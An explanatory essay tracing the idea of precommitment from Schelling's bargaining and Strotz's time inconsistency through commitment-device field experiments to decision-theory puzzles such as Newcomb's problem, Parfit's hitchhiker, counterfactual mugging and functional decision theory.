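# Precommitment: what the word means in game theory, behavioral economics, rationalist decision theory and AI safety

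## Two senses from economics: binding yourself against an opponent and against your later self

Precommitment means fixing now what one will do later. The stock example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The word comes from 1950s economics, and several fields now use it in different senses. Game theorists mean a move against an opponent, as when a negotiator gives up the power to concede and so becomes harder to push. Behavioral economists mean a restraint on one's own later self, such as locking savings away until December. Decision theorists use the word in thought experiments about a predictor, a party that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, so that committing early can change what the predictor does. In AI safety and on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, it can also mean settling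 on a policy (a rule for every situation that might arise) before learning what other agents have done. The uses against an opponent and against a later self are the oldest, and both go back to economics papers from the mid-1950s.

### Binding yourself against an opponent

Thomas Schelling came to the subject partly from practice, having spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considered a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer and whose owner would accept much less. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. But each would concede rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so there is no obvious price at which to stop. Schelling argued that one side can create a stopping point by giving up some of its own freedom: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

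His buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Before the bet, buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off, and a seller who held out for that price might have got it. After the bet, the same price leaves him $4,000 worse off, and even at a dollar over $16,000 he loses about $1,000 by buying. So he will refuse any higher price, and the seller, who can inspect the bet, knows this. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than the house, it sells for $16,000. Because the buyer really won't pay more, he can usually prove it more easily than if he were bluffing.

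An army that burns the bridge behind it uses the same mechanism. While the bridge stands, the enemy may expect the army to retreat across it under enough pressure. Once the bridge is gone, the enemy can see that the army has to fight, and may decide against an attack it would otherwise have made. Burning the bridge removes an option and makes the army no stronger, so it helps only by changing what the enemy expects and therefore does.

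For this to work, the commitment has to be irrevocable, visible to the other side, and made before the other side commits itself. The bet on the house may not be irrevocable, because the seller can offer the third party, who would collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much. Visibility matters because a commitment the seller doesn't know about won't change the seller's demands, and the buyer will have given up his flexibility for nothing. A negotiator who stakes his reputation on standing firm therefore needs an audience, and an opponent who has no such audience may insist on secret talks.

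Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller know what the house is worth to each other, whoever first attaches the words to an offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that they bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer on signature, but the other party learns of it only on delivery, so if two letters cross in the post, both writers can be bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. It can then help to be out of reach of the mail, and for the other party to know this, because a commitment cannot deter someone who is unable to receive it.

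Schelling thought people commonly used the tactic, though he conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether they do so by calculation, instinct or accident. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that any negotiator who settles for much less than $2 is incompetent. They can then threaten management with a strike they no longer have the power to call off. If Congress has fixed an American delegation's position by law, and the delegation cannot get the law changed in time, it holds firmer than one with full discretion. But the talks fail if the fixed position demands more than the other side can concede.

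The problem is sharper with threats, because people often threaten to do things they would not want to do. A driver who threatens to ram a car that will not give way gains nothing by ramming it once the threat has failed. His threat is not credible, meaning that others have no reason to expect him to carry it out, unless he can change his own incentives beforehand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) applied this point to nuclear deterrence. A state can make a threat credible by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path of advance, or by making fulfillment a matter of national honor. The more certain it is that the state would act, the less likely it is to have to. The target of a threat can also commit itself, provided it does so before the threat is made. Schelling's example was a police officer with numbered, unerasable tickets, who writes down the license number before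 speaking to the driver and so can no longer agree to withdraw the ticket.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row first chooses D or No-D, and then Column chooses U or No-U. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
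| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by playing U whatever Row does, getting 4 rather than 3 after No-D and 2 rather than 1 after D. Row expects U, so Row compares 1 for No-D with 2 for D and plays D. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Column commits to No-U where Row can see it, Row compares 4 for No-D with 3 for D and plays No-D, and Column gets 3. If making the commitment subtracts 0.2 from that payoff, Column still gets 2.8 rather than 2, and it would gain with any deduction smaller than 1.

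Row has to know about the commitment. If Column binds itself in secret, Row still plays D, and Column gets 1, the worst payoff in the table, less the cost of the commitment. Yudkowsky adds that Column would be wiser to promise No-U only in return for No-D. Row would then be choosing between 4 and 2 instead of between 4 and 3, and Column would still get 2 if Row failed to notice the promise. Column's preferences stay the same throughout. It prefers 4 to 3 both before the game and after Row has played No-D, but it pays to give up the 4 because that is how it gets Row to play No-D.

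Games like this one depend on who moves when and who knows what, and the game theory of the 1950s mostly left both out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that most theorists then used models that recorded only what each group of players could guarantee itself by cooperating, which assumed that commitment was not a problem. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the later theory of games without binding agreements, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much it matters whether players can commit.

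### Binding yourself against your later self

Robert Strotz studied a problem that involves no opponent. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan for spending his money over time will keep to it if everything turns out as he expected and he is free to reconsider. In general the person will not, because of how he discounts the future, that is, how much less a benefit counts for him the later it comes.

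Strotz gave each future satisfaction a weight λ(t − τ), where t is the date of the satisfaction and τ is the date of the decision. The weight depends on how far off the satisfaction is, so it changes as the date approaches. He proved that a person will keep preferring the original plan despite this change only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that each further day of delay shrinks a benefit by the same proportion. With any other pattern, a person will generally prefer one later action now and a different one when the time comes, which economists now call time inconsistency. Strotz suspected that most people start out with weights that favor the very near future, and he took the familiar resolution to begin saving next month as a sign of this.

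Suppose a person values everything in the future at half its full value, however far off it is. A task takes effort he rates at 6 on the day he does it and brings a benefit he rates at 8 the day after. The day before the task, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so he values the task at −3 + 4 = +1 and plans to do it. On the day, only the benefit is halved, so the task is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and he puts it off. His preference has reversed even though he has learned nothing new. Someone who instead halves values for each day of delay, as Strotz's formula requires, would rate the task at −3 + 2 = −1 the day before and −6 + 4 = −2 on the day. That person never plans to do the task, so there is no plan to reverse.

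Strotz saw that a person who knows this about himself can do two things. He can "precommit" by removing the later option or arranging a penalty for taking it. In the example, an arrangement that forces him to do the task is worth +1 to him the day before, so he would give up as much as 1 to have it. He can also do what Strotz called consistent planning, which means discarding every plan he can foresee breaking and choosing the best of the rest. Suppose there is also a lighter task that takes effort of 1 and brings a benefit of 2.5 the next day. It is worth only 0.75 to him the day before, but it is still worth +0.25 on the day, so he will actually do it. A consistent planner picks the lighter task and accepts a value of 0.75 instead of 1.

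Strotz drew most of his evidence that people want to be bound from everyday life. People bought insurance policies and joined Christmas Clubs, savings schemes for the holidays, at rates of return that were hard to justify. He himself took his academic salary in twelve installments instead of nine, forgoing the interest he could have earned on earlier payments. He thought he had to explain why people did not bind themselves more often, and he attributed it to uncertainty. Tastes and opportunities change in ways nobody foresees, and people will also pay to keep their options open.

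Strotz was less sure whether anyone should help them do it. If the person today and the person next week disagree, it is not obvious whose wishes count, and he compared the question to weighing the interests of different people. He suggested trusting a person's decisions about dates that are all some way off, and worrying about those that involve an immediate satisfaction. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, a recent bioethics paper, separates advance healthcare directives, which govern people who can no longer decide for themselves, from the agreements by which gamblers have casinos turn them away, which govern people who can still decide but have changed their minds.

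### How one word came to cover both

The word "precommitment" comes from Strotz, who put "precommit" in quotation marks on his first page and later wrote of a "strategy of precommitment". Schelling's essay instead uses "commitment", "self-commitment" and the power "to bind oneself". Looking back in 1993, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had thought of it simply as "the idea of commitment". Fontaine also attributes "precommitment" to Strotz in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (2024), a history of Schelling's idea.

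The two senses were connected early on. In the late 1950s Schelling remarked, citing a game theory textbook, that a person who wants to diet but does not trust himself can use a bargainer's tactic on himself. According to Fontaine, the psychologist George Ainslie drew the connection in a 1975 survey of research on impulsiveness, where he cited Strotz and noted that a person's bargaining with himself resembled Schelling's bargaining between people. Schelling began to work seriously on the subject after joining a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse in 1976. He came to describe a smoker who wants to quit as two selves competing for control, who can use much the same tactics as two countries. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, he listed some everyday tactics, such as putting the alarm clock across the room so that turning it off means getting out of bed.

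Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, did the most to popularize the use of the Ulysses story to describe both kinds of case. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster says a person commits himself by acting now so that he will have fewer options later than he otherwise would. This definition covers both the mast and the burnt bridge, but it fits Schelling's bet less well because the buyer can still pay $17,000 if he is willing to forfeit the $5,000. Economists therefore usually speak of a commitment device, which may either remove an option or attach a penalty to it.

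A definition in terms of options omits the purpose of reducing them, which Elster came to think mattered. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he observed that people precommit against anger, but also precommit to anger to get their way. He had earlier treated constitutions as cases of a society binding itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people only try to bind others, and Elster now thought this was closer to the truth than his earlier view, though too stark. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), Elster then distinguished strategic precommitment, which is meant to influence other people's behavior, from nonstrategic precommitment, which is meant to influence one's own.

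The two senses differ in whether a private resolution would be enough, if the person could keep it. It would be enough for Ulysses, whose problem is entirely with himself, and for the man with the unpleasant task, but not for Column or the house buyer, because Row and the seller would act as before. The senses also differ in that Ulysses fears his preferences will change when he hears the song, whereas Column's stay the same throughout.

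### What happens when people can buy commitment

Strotz's theory predicts that some people will accept restrictions that bring them no other benefit, and experiments have found that they do. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students set binding deadlines for their own essays. A student who cared only about flexibility would have chosen the last permissible date for every essay, but *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) puts take-up at 68%. In a second study, of paid proofreading, people who set their own deadlines did better than people with a single final deadline but worse than people whom the experimenters gave evenly spaced ones, so they had not chosen the most effective deadlines.

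Savings accounts have produced the largest body of evidence. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they chose. Of those who received the offer, 28% opened the account, and savings rose by 81% on average. But half of the people who opened one never made another deposit, and six of the 62 who set a target amount reached it within a year. J-PAL (2021), a research center that promotes randomized trials on poverty, found that more than a fifth of the people offered each of twenty-one commitment savings products opened an account, but some of them did not use it.

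John ran a trial, also in the Philippines, that shows how an average can mislead. All 913 participants lived in low-income areas, drew up a personal savings plan and received an ordinary account. A random half could then turn the plan into a binding contract, with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and a default penalty that they chose themselves and that went to charity, and 27% of them did. By the date of their savings goals, people offered the contract had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than a control group, who had saved 27. That average includes everyone who turned the contract down. Among those who signed it, 55% defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened.

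John's explanation is that many people knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too weak. The earlier example shows how this can hurt them. On the day, the task that costs 6 and pays 8 is worth −2 to the man, so he will do it only if he faces a same-day fine of more than 2 for skipping it. Suppose he expects to count the reward at 70% of its value that day, when he will actually count it at half. He then expects the task to be worth −6 + 5.6 = −0.4, so he signs up for a fine of 0.5. On the day he skips the task and pays the fine, which leaves him worse off than if nobody had offered him the contract.

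John found that most savers either stopped at once or finished their plans. This pattern counts against bad luck as the explanation, because the shocks that people on low incomes suffer would tend to interrupt plans at every stage. People who scored as more aware of their own inconsistency were also less likely to sign, and those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This evidence is more tentative than the default rate itself, because the measure of awareness is a proxy built from survey answers. A person can gain from a plan he does not complete, but that is a weak defense of the plans for people who stopped after the opening deposit.

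Signing up for a commitment contract also may not show a wish for self-control at all. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues report a field experiment on gym attendance in which they offered 1,248 participants contracts for going more often and contracts for going less often. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. It is hard to see how both could serve the same person's long-run plan, and some of the demand presumably came from people misjudging what the contracts were worth to them. Demand fell when the researchers made participants more aware of their own time inconsistency. Strotz's account, in which people commit themselves because they see the problem, would suggest a rise. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left participants worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy per visit would have changed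 attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

A field experiment in Peru supports this. Fávara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, let people choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack in advance and found high demand for precommitment. They then overrode some of the advance choices, so that people had to choose again on the spot. Those who had committed to the healthy snack now chose it less often, as Strotz would have expected. But those who had committed to the unhealthy snack became more likely to choose the healthy one, which their commitment would have prevented. A preference for immediate pleasure cannot easily explain the second change. Some of these people may simply have given a different answer when they had to choose twice, and holding them to the first answer would not have helped them.

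## Precommitment when someone predicts your choice

Schelling's house buyer needed a bet that the seller could inspect. Decision theorists later imagined someone who needs no such evidence because she can predict what the agent will do. A firm private intention may then influence her as much as an enforceable contract would, which makes it harder to say what counts as precommitment.

### Newcomb's problem

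The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted his choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that he would take only that box.

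| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box find the $1,000,000 99% of the time, so they can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yet in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. With these sums, one-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the conflict doesn't depend on a near-perfect predictor.

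Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act he would most like to learn he had done. If he learned that he had taken only box B, he would conclude that he was very probably a millionaire, so under EDT he takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that he should choose the act with the best causal effects. The predictor has gone, so nothing the agent does now can change p, the probability that box B is full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 to him, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so under CDT he takes both. If he knows himself well, he also expects box B to be empty.

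The two camps agree that an agent who hears of the problem early enough should bind himself to take one box before the predictor examines him. Binding himself causes her to expect him to take only that box, and so to fill it. Even a causal decision theorist will therefore value the binding at $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. After she has made her prediction, binding himself can only cost him the $1,000 in box A. The narrator of *Why one-box?*, an online dialogue about the problem, thinks a two-boxer should therefore agree that the best theory to follow is one that takes one box whenever the prediction still lies ahead, though a two-boxer can accept this and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

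Yudkowsky and Soares use the offer of a binding contract to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the similar smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Refraining from smoking would be good news but would save nobody, and causal decision theorists have argued that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is the same mistake. But an agent who follows causal decision theory would gladly sign a contract to take one box and turn down a contract never to smoke. Signing the first changes what the predictor does, while signing the second has no effect on whether the agent gets cancer.

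### An AI that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, applied to AI the point on which both camps agree. His predictor is Omega, a superintelligence that has been right in all 100 observed rounds. A person who wants to bind himself usually needs outside help, such as a third party to hold the stakes. An AI that can edit its own source code has what Yudkowsky called "a cheap method of precommitment", because it can replace the reasoning that leads it to take two boxes. He concluded that a two-boxing AI will rewrite itself to take one box if it considers in advance that it might face the problem.

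The AI can do this without doubting CDT, because the edit changes the code that Omega examines before filling the box, which is an ordinary causal effect. But if Omega made its prediction on Sunday and the AI first considers the edit on Monday, the edit cannot change what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would therefore give up CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a predictor who decides before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist then ends up with $1,000 however good he is at binding himself, because he never has a chance to do it in time.

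If the AI expects to face some problem of this kind but doesn't know its exact form, a rule about boxes would be too narrow. The AI would have to turn itself into an agent whose disposition earns high rewards on such problems in general. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a formal theory of such an agent, but that writing it up was turning into a small book. *Timeless Decision Theory* followed in 2010 and *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017.

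### Parfit's hitchhiker

Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, has no obvious reason for handing out boxes. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* recommends the hitchhiker problem instead, partly because its predictor has an ordinary motive, which is to be paid for a ride. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000.

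Suppose she judges true and false promises equally well. An agent who will pay has a 99% chance of a rescue worth $999,000 to him after the fare, an expected value of about $989,000. An agent who will not pay has a 1% chance of a free rescue, an expected value of $10,000.

But the agent decides whether to pay once he is safe in the city. Under CDT he keeps the money, since paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT he also keeps it, even though he would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem he does not know what is in box B, and his choice is evidence about it. In the city he already knows he has survived, so paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. Either agent can foresee this in the desert, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

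Both would do better if they could bind themselves to pay, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. A contract that fined the agent $1,500 for keeping the fare would be enough, because in the city he would then rather pay the $1,000 fare than the fine. The house buyer used the same device, and it would work even on a driver who could not read faces, provided she saw the contract. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), gets home without a contract. He chooses as if he were setting the output of his decision procedure everywhere that anyone computes or predicts it. When he imagines refusing in the city, he also imagines the driver foreseeing the refusal and leaving him in the desert, so he pays.

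Parfit (1984) told a milder story in *Reasons and Persons*. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers a stranger "a great reward" to drive him home. He doesn't specify the amount, and the worst he faces is a night in the desert. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. The stranger can therefore tell that he would break his promise to pay once he was home.

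Parfit wanted to show that such a person can do badly even if he always makes the choice that is best for him. He did not think this refuted the view that a rational person pursues his own interest, since on that view the man has good reason to become trustworthy if he can. Parfit also considered the objection that the man could decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise. He replied that a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Unless the man's disposition changes, he will break the promise once he is home, so resolving to keep it gives the stranger no reason to believe him.

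### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued. Omega, which everyone knows to be honest, will meet the agent only once. It tells him that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks him for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay on tails.

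Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100. An agent who knew about the game in advance could contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if he refused Omega, and on tails he would then prefer to pay the $100. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late for a contract or an edit to the agent's own code to help.

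An "updateless" agent pays anyway. Once most agents learn that the coin came up tails, they drop the heads case from their calculations and compare −$100 with zero. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best before the coin landed. A commenter under Nesov's post explained this as acting "as your past self would have precommitted to doing in your situation." Despite the name, the agent still uses what it sees, because it has to see tails and hear Omega's request to know that it is in the situation where its policy is to pay. But it does not rank the policies again in light of the result. Arbital applies the same idea to the hitchhiker. The best policy for an updateless agent includes paying the driver once it sees that it has reached the city, and it does not work out a new policy when it arrives.

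Agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory calls this dynamic inconsistency, another name for time inconsistency, and compares it to people snoozing their alarms. The comparison with Strotz's problem is only partly right, because a person who plans a task and then puts it off has learned nothing new, whereas this agent has learned how the coin landed. People usually do better by acting on what they learn, so refusing Omega is easier to defend than procrastinating.

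Intuitions about the case also vary with how it is told. According to LessWrong's summary, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such requests in their world. Nesov noted that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be a reason to keep the $100, since an agent who pays on tails ends up poorer.

Another commenter on the post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p is above about 33%. Nesov's agent knows he is dealing with Omega, so he pays if he ranks the policies using that knowledge. If he ranks them by what he believed before he had heard of either being, the answer depends on how likely he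 thought each was. So an instruction to do what looked best beforehand also needs to specify how much the agent knew at that point.

### What still counts as precommitting

The house buyer precommitted at an identifiable time by making a bet, whereas the updateless agent may have done nothing before Omega arrived. LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Pre-Commitment*, distinguishes formal from effective precommitment to cover such cases. An agent precommits formally by taking a specific, visible step, such as publicly announcing a plan, handing over a deposit or rewriting its source code. Effective precommitment requires no such step, because in a deterministic universe an agent is already set to do whatever it will do, and someone who knew enough about the agent and its surroundings could predict it. On this view, formal precommitment differs only in being easier to predict. Either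 kind will get the agent the million as long as Omega can detect it.

Under this distinction, an honest hitchhiker who has signed nothing counts as effectively precommitted, but so does a person who always takes both boxes, even if he has never heard of the problem. This broadens the word considerably, from something a person does to a fact about how he will behave. The broader meaning explains some of the disagreement over timing. Two-boxers usually have a formal step in mind, and they hold that the agent had to take it before Omega made its prediction. One-boxers think the agent can still get the million, because if he takes only box B now, Omega will have predicted it.

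Meacham similarly distinguished two ways of understanding the power to bind oneself. It could consist of extra options, each leading directly to the outcome that some plan would have produced, or of willpower, which ensures that the agent always carries out his plans. Meacham argued that willpower does not help an agent who keeps following a standard decision theory. If the plan agrees with the theory, he would have done the same thing anyway, and if it conflicts, he cannot carry it out while still following the theory. A CDT hitchhiker can therefore gain from a contract, but he cannot gain from willpower without ceasing to be a CDT agent.

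Meacham also described a "cohesive" decision theory, under which people do whatever they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. They need no willpower, foresight or earlier plan. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz groups this theory with FDT. Agents who follow such theories choose an act deliberately, because agents who do well are disposed to choose it, rather than blindly carrying out an earlier plan.

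People can easily talk past each other about precommitment, as an April 2026 exchange on LessWrong showed. An essay on the benefits of precommitment defined it as a commitment about one's own future behavior and used the hitchhiker to show how it helps people cooperate. A commenter objected that the essay kept shifting between this definition and the standard one, in which a commitment also restricts later choices. The commenter added that FDT solves the hitchhiker's problem without precommitment in the usual sense, although one could say that precommitments are built into FDT everywhere. Anyone who valued honesty at $1,001 or more would also pay the driver. The essay's author amended the definition to say that such commitments typically narrow one's later options, but maintained that FDT works because it gives an agent more power to precommit than CDT, which gives almost none.

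If "precommit" has its formal sense, the author's reply is wrong. A CDT agent can sign a contract, and one that can edit its own code will do so if it sees Newcomb's problem coming. The reply is more plausible as a claim about effective precommitment, since a CDT agent cannot become someone who pays merely by intending to. But in that sense the CDT agent is also precommitted, to keeping the $1,000, so it does not lack the power the author credits to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same behavior in the opposite way, listing as one of FDT's advantages that its followers don't need binding precommitments.

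## Why rationalists treat the need to precommit as a defect

Binding oneself usually means giving something up. Column gave up 0.2 to make its promise visible, and Strotz gave up interest on his salary by taking it in twelve installments. Many rationalists, as people in the community around LessWrong call themselves, think an agent who has to make such sacrifices may be using the wrong decision theory. Yudkowsky developed this argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*, starting from the work of McClennen, who devised Row and Column's game.

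### Sophisticated and resolute choice

McClennen compared two ways of dealing with a later self who will want something different. A sophisticated chooser predicts what the later self will do and adjusts present choices accordingly, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it.

The Allais paradox is an inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, although this is the first choice again with only a 34% chance that it will count.

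Yudkowsky shows how a person with both preferences can lose money. A die roll at noon gives him a 34% chance of staying in a game. If he stays in, at 12:05 he gets either the certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500, depending on how a switch is set. The switch starts at $2,400. Before noon he prefers the gamble, so he pays a penny to move the switch. If he is still in after the roll, he prefers the certain money and pays another penny to move it back. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and either leaves the switch alone or pays to have it locked. A resolute chooser moves the switch once and leaves it there, so he doesn't pay for a lock.

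McClennen concluded that it is better to be resolute, but Yudkowsky thinks it is better still not to need resolve. Someone who ranked both pairs of gambles the same way would want the same thing before and after noon, and so would have no need to precommit. This is hard to dispute in the Allais case, where the need comes entirely from the person's own preferences. It is less obvious that the same is true of an agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem.

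### The test of time-invariance

A CDT agent would bind himself to take one box if he could do so before the prediction, but if he were still unbound afterward, he would take both. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal decision theorist can deny that the agent's preferences have reversed. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 the whole time. He binds himself for the same reason as Column, to influence someone else, and he can do that only before the prediction.

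Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if an action leads to the same outcome no matter when the agent decided to take it. He argues that deciding early gains nothing in such a problem, so an agent who would pay to do it must decide inconsistently. Newcomb's problem seems to be time-invariant. The predictor is as reliable with people who decide on the spot as with people who have bound themselves, so one-boxers of both kinds usually get the million. A CDT agent would still pay to bind himself to one-boxing, even though he could one-box without paying.

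Causal decision theorists object that, in Newcomb's problem, a person who binds himself in advance causes the million to be in the box, while a person who takes one box on the spot only receives it. Yudkowsky thinks this difference should not count, because people decide for the sake of outcomes and the outcomes are the same.

He tests EDT by the same standard with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The Chocolate Soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000 after the study. Each subject then picks an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.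 An EDT agent values his options as follows.

| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Binds himself before drinking | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Chooses after drinking | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Before an evidential decision theorist drinks the soda, committing to an ice cream flavor gives him no evidence about which soda he will get, so he prefers vanilla for the extra $1,000. Afterward, he eats chocolate because choosing it would be welcome evidence about which soda he drank. Vanilla would leave him $1,000 richer whichever soda he drank and whenever he decided on it. He could object that the two decisions give him different evidence. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the causal decision theorist's excuse that the two decisions have different effects.

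The soda case also exposes a difficulty with the test. People who choose vanilla on the spot get $101,000 on average, while people who bound themselves to it beforehand would get $501,000. Deciding early appears far more profitable, but only because most people who choose vanilla on the spot have drunk the Vanilla Soda. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by asking what the same person would have received if he had decided at another time. In the soda case the answer is clear, because he would have drunk the same soda. In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on whether the contents of the box stay fixed when we imagine him deciding late, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that. Yudkowsky concedes that his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement."

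Yudkowsky also makes the charge, which is harder to deny, that agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) are reflectively inconsistent, meaning that they wish they had a different way of deciding. A CDT agent who sees Newcomb's problem coming does wish this. But such a wish doesn't always show a fault. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that can monitor a woman's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. She would be right to change how she decides if she could, even though nothing was wrong with how she decided before.

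To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky counts only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how the agent reaches the decision. He thinks Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor rewards people who take one box, whatever their reason. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that the predictor was rewarding irrationality. They assumed that taking one box is irrational, so their argument cannot persuade someone who doubts this.

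### Acting as if already bound

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for FDT with a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. An agent who sees two full boxes takes both under CDT and EDT, since he can see that the million is there, but takes only box B under FDT.

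Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of agent, and everyone takes the $1,000 if box B is empty. Agents who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box average $990,010, and agents who would take it average $11,000. With enough notice, a CDT or EDT agent would therefore bind himself to leave it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to "behave as though one has precommitted," provided that others can predict it. Precommitting takes foresight and may cost money. An FDT agent needs neither because, when the time comes, he does what he would ideally have bound himself to do.

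A causal decision theorist can accept the first half of this inference and deny the second, because only the early commitment affects what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares say the inference gets its force from results, since FDT agents nearly always find a full box and the other agents nearly always find an empty one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Causal decision theory does not do this when agents who follow it would rewrite themselves to decide differently. By their account, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may then be right to bind himself on Sunday to taking one box and, if he did not, right to take both on Monday. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the word "rational" only for ways of deciding that the best theory recommends.

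This is partly a dispute about a word, but Joyce gave a more substantial reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets $1,000,000. When Irene asks, Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. Irene could have had $1,001,000, while Rachel could never have had more than $1,000. Rachel can therefore regret the kind of person she is without thinking she chose badly.

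### When the other party cannot predict you

Even if the argument works for Newcomb's problem, it may not cover the game McClennen used. Yudkowsky admits that the game may not be time-invariant, because McClennen never specified that Row can predict Column. Column may have to do something that Row can verify, as states do in diplomacy.

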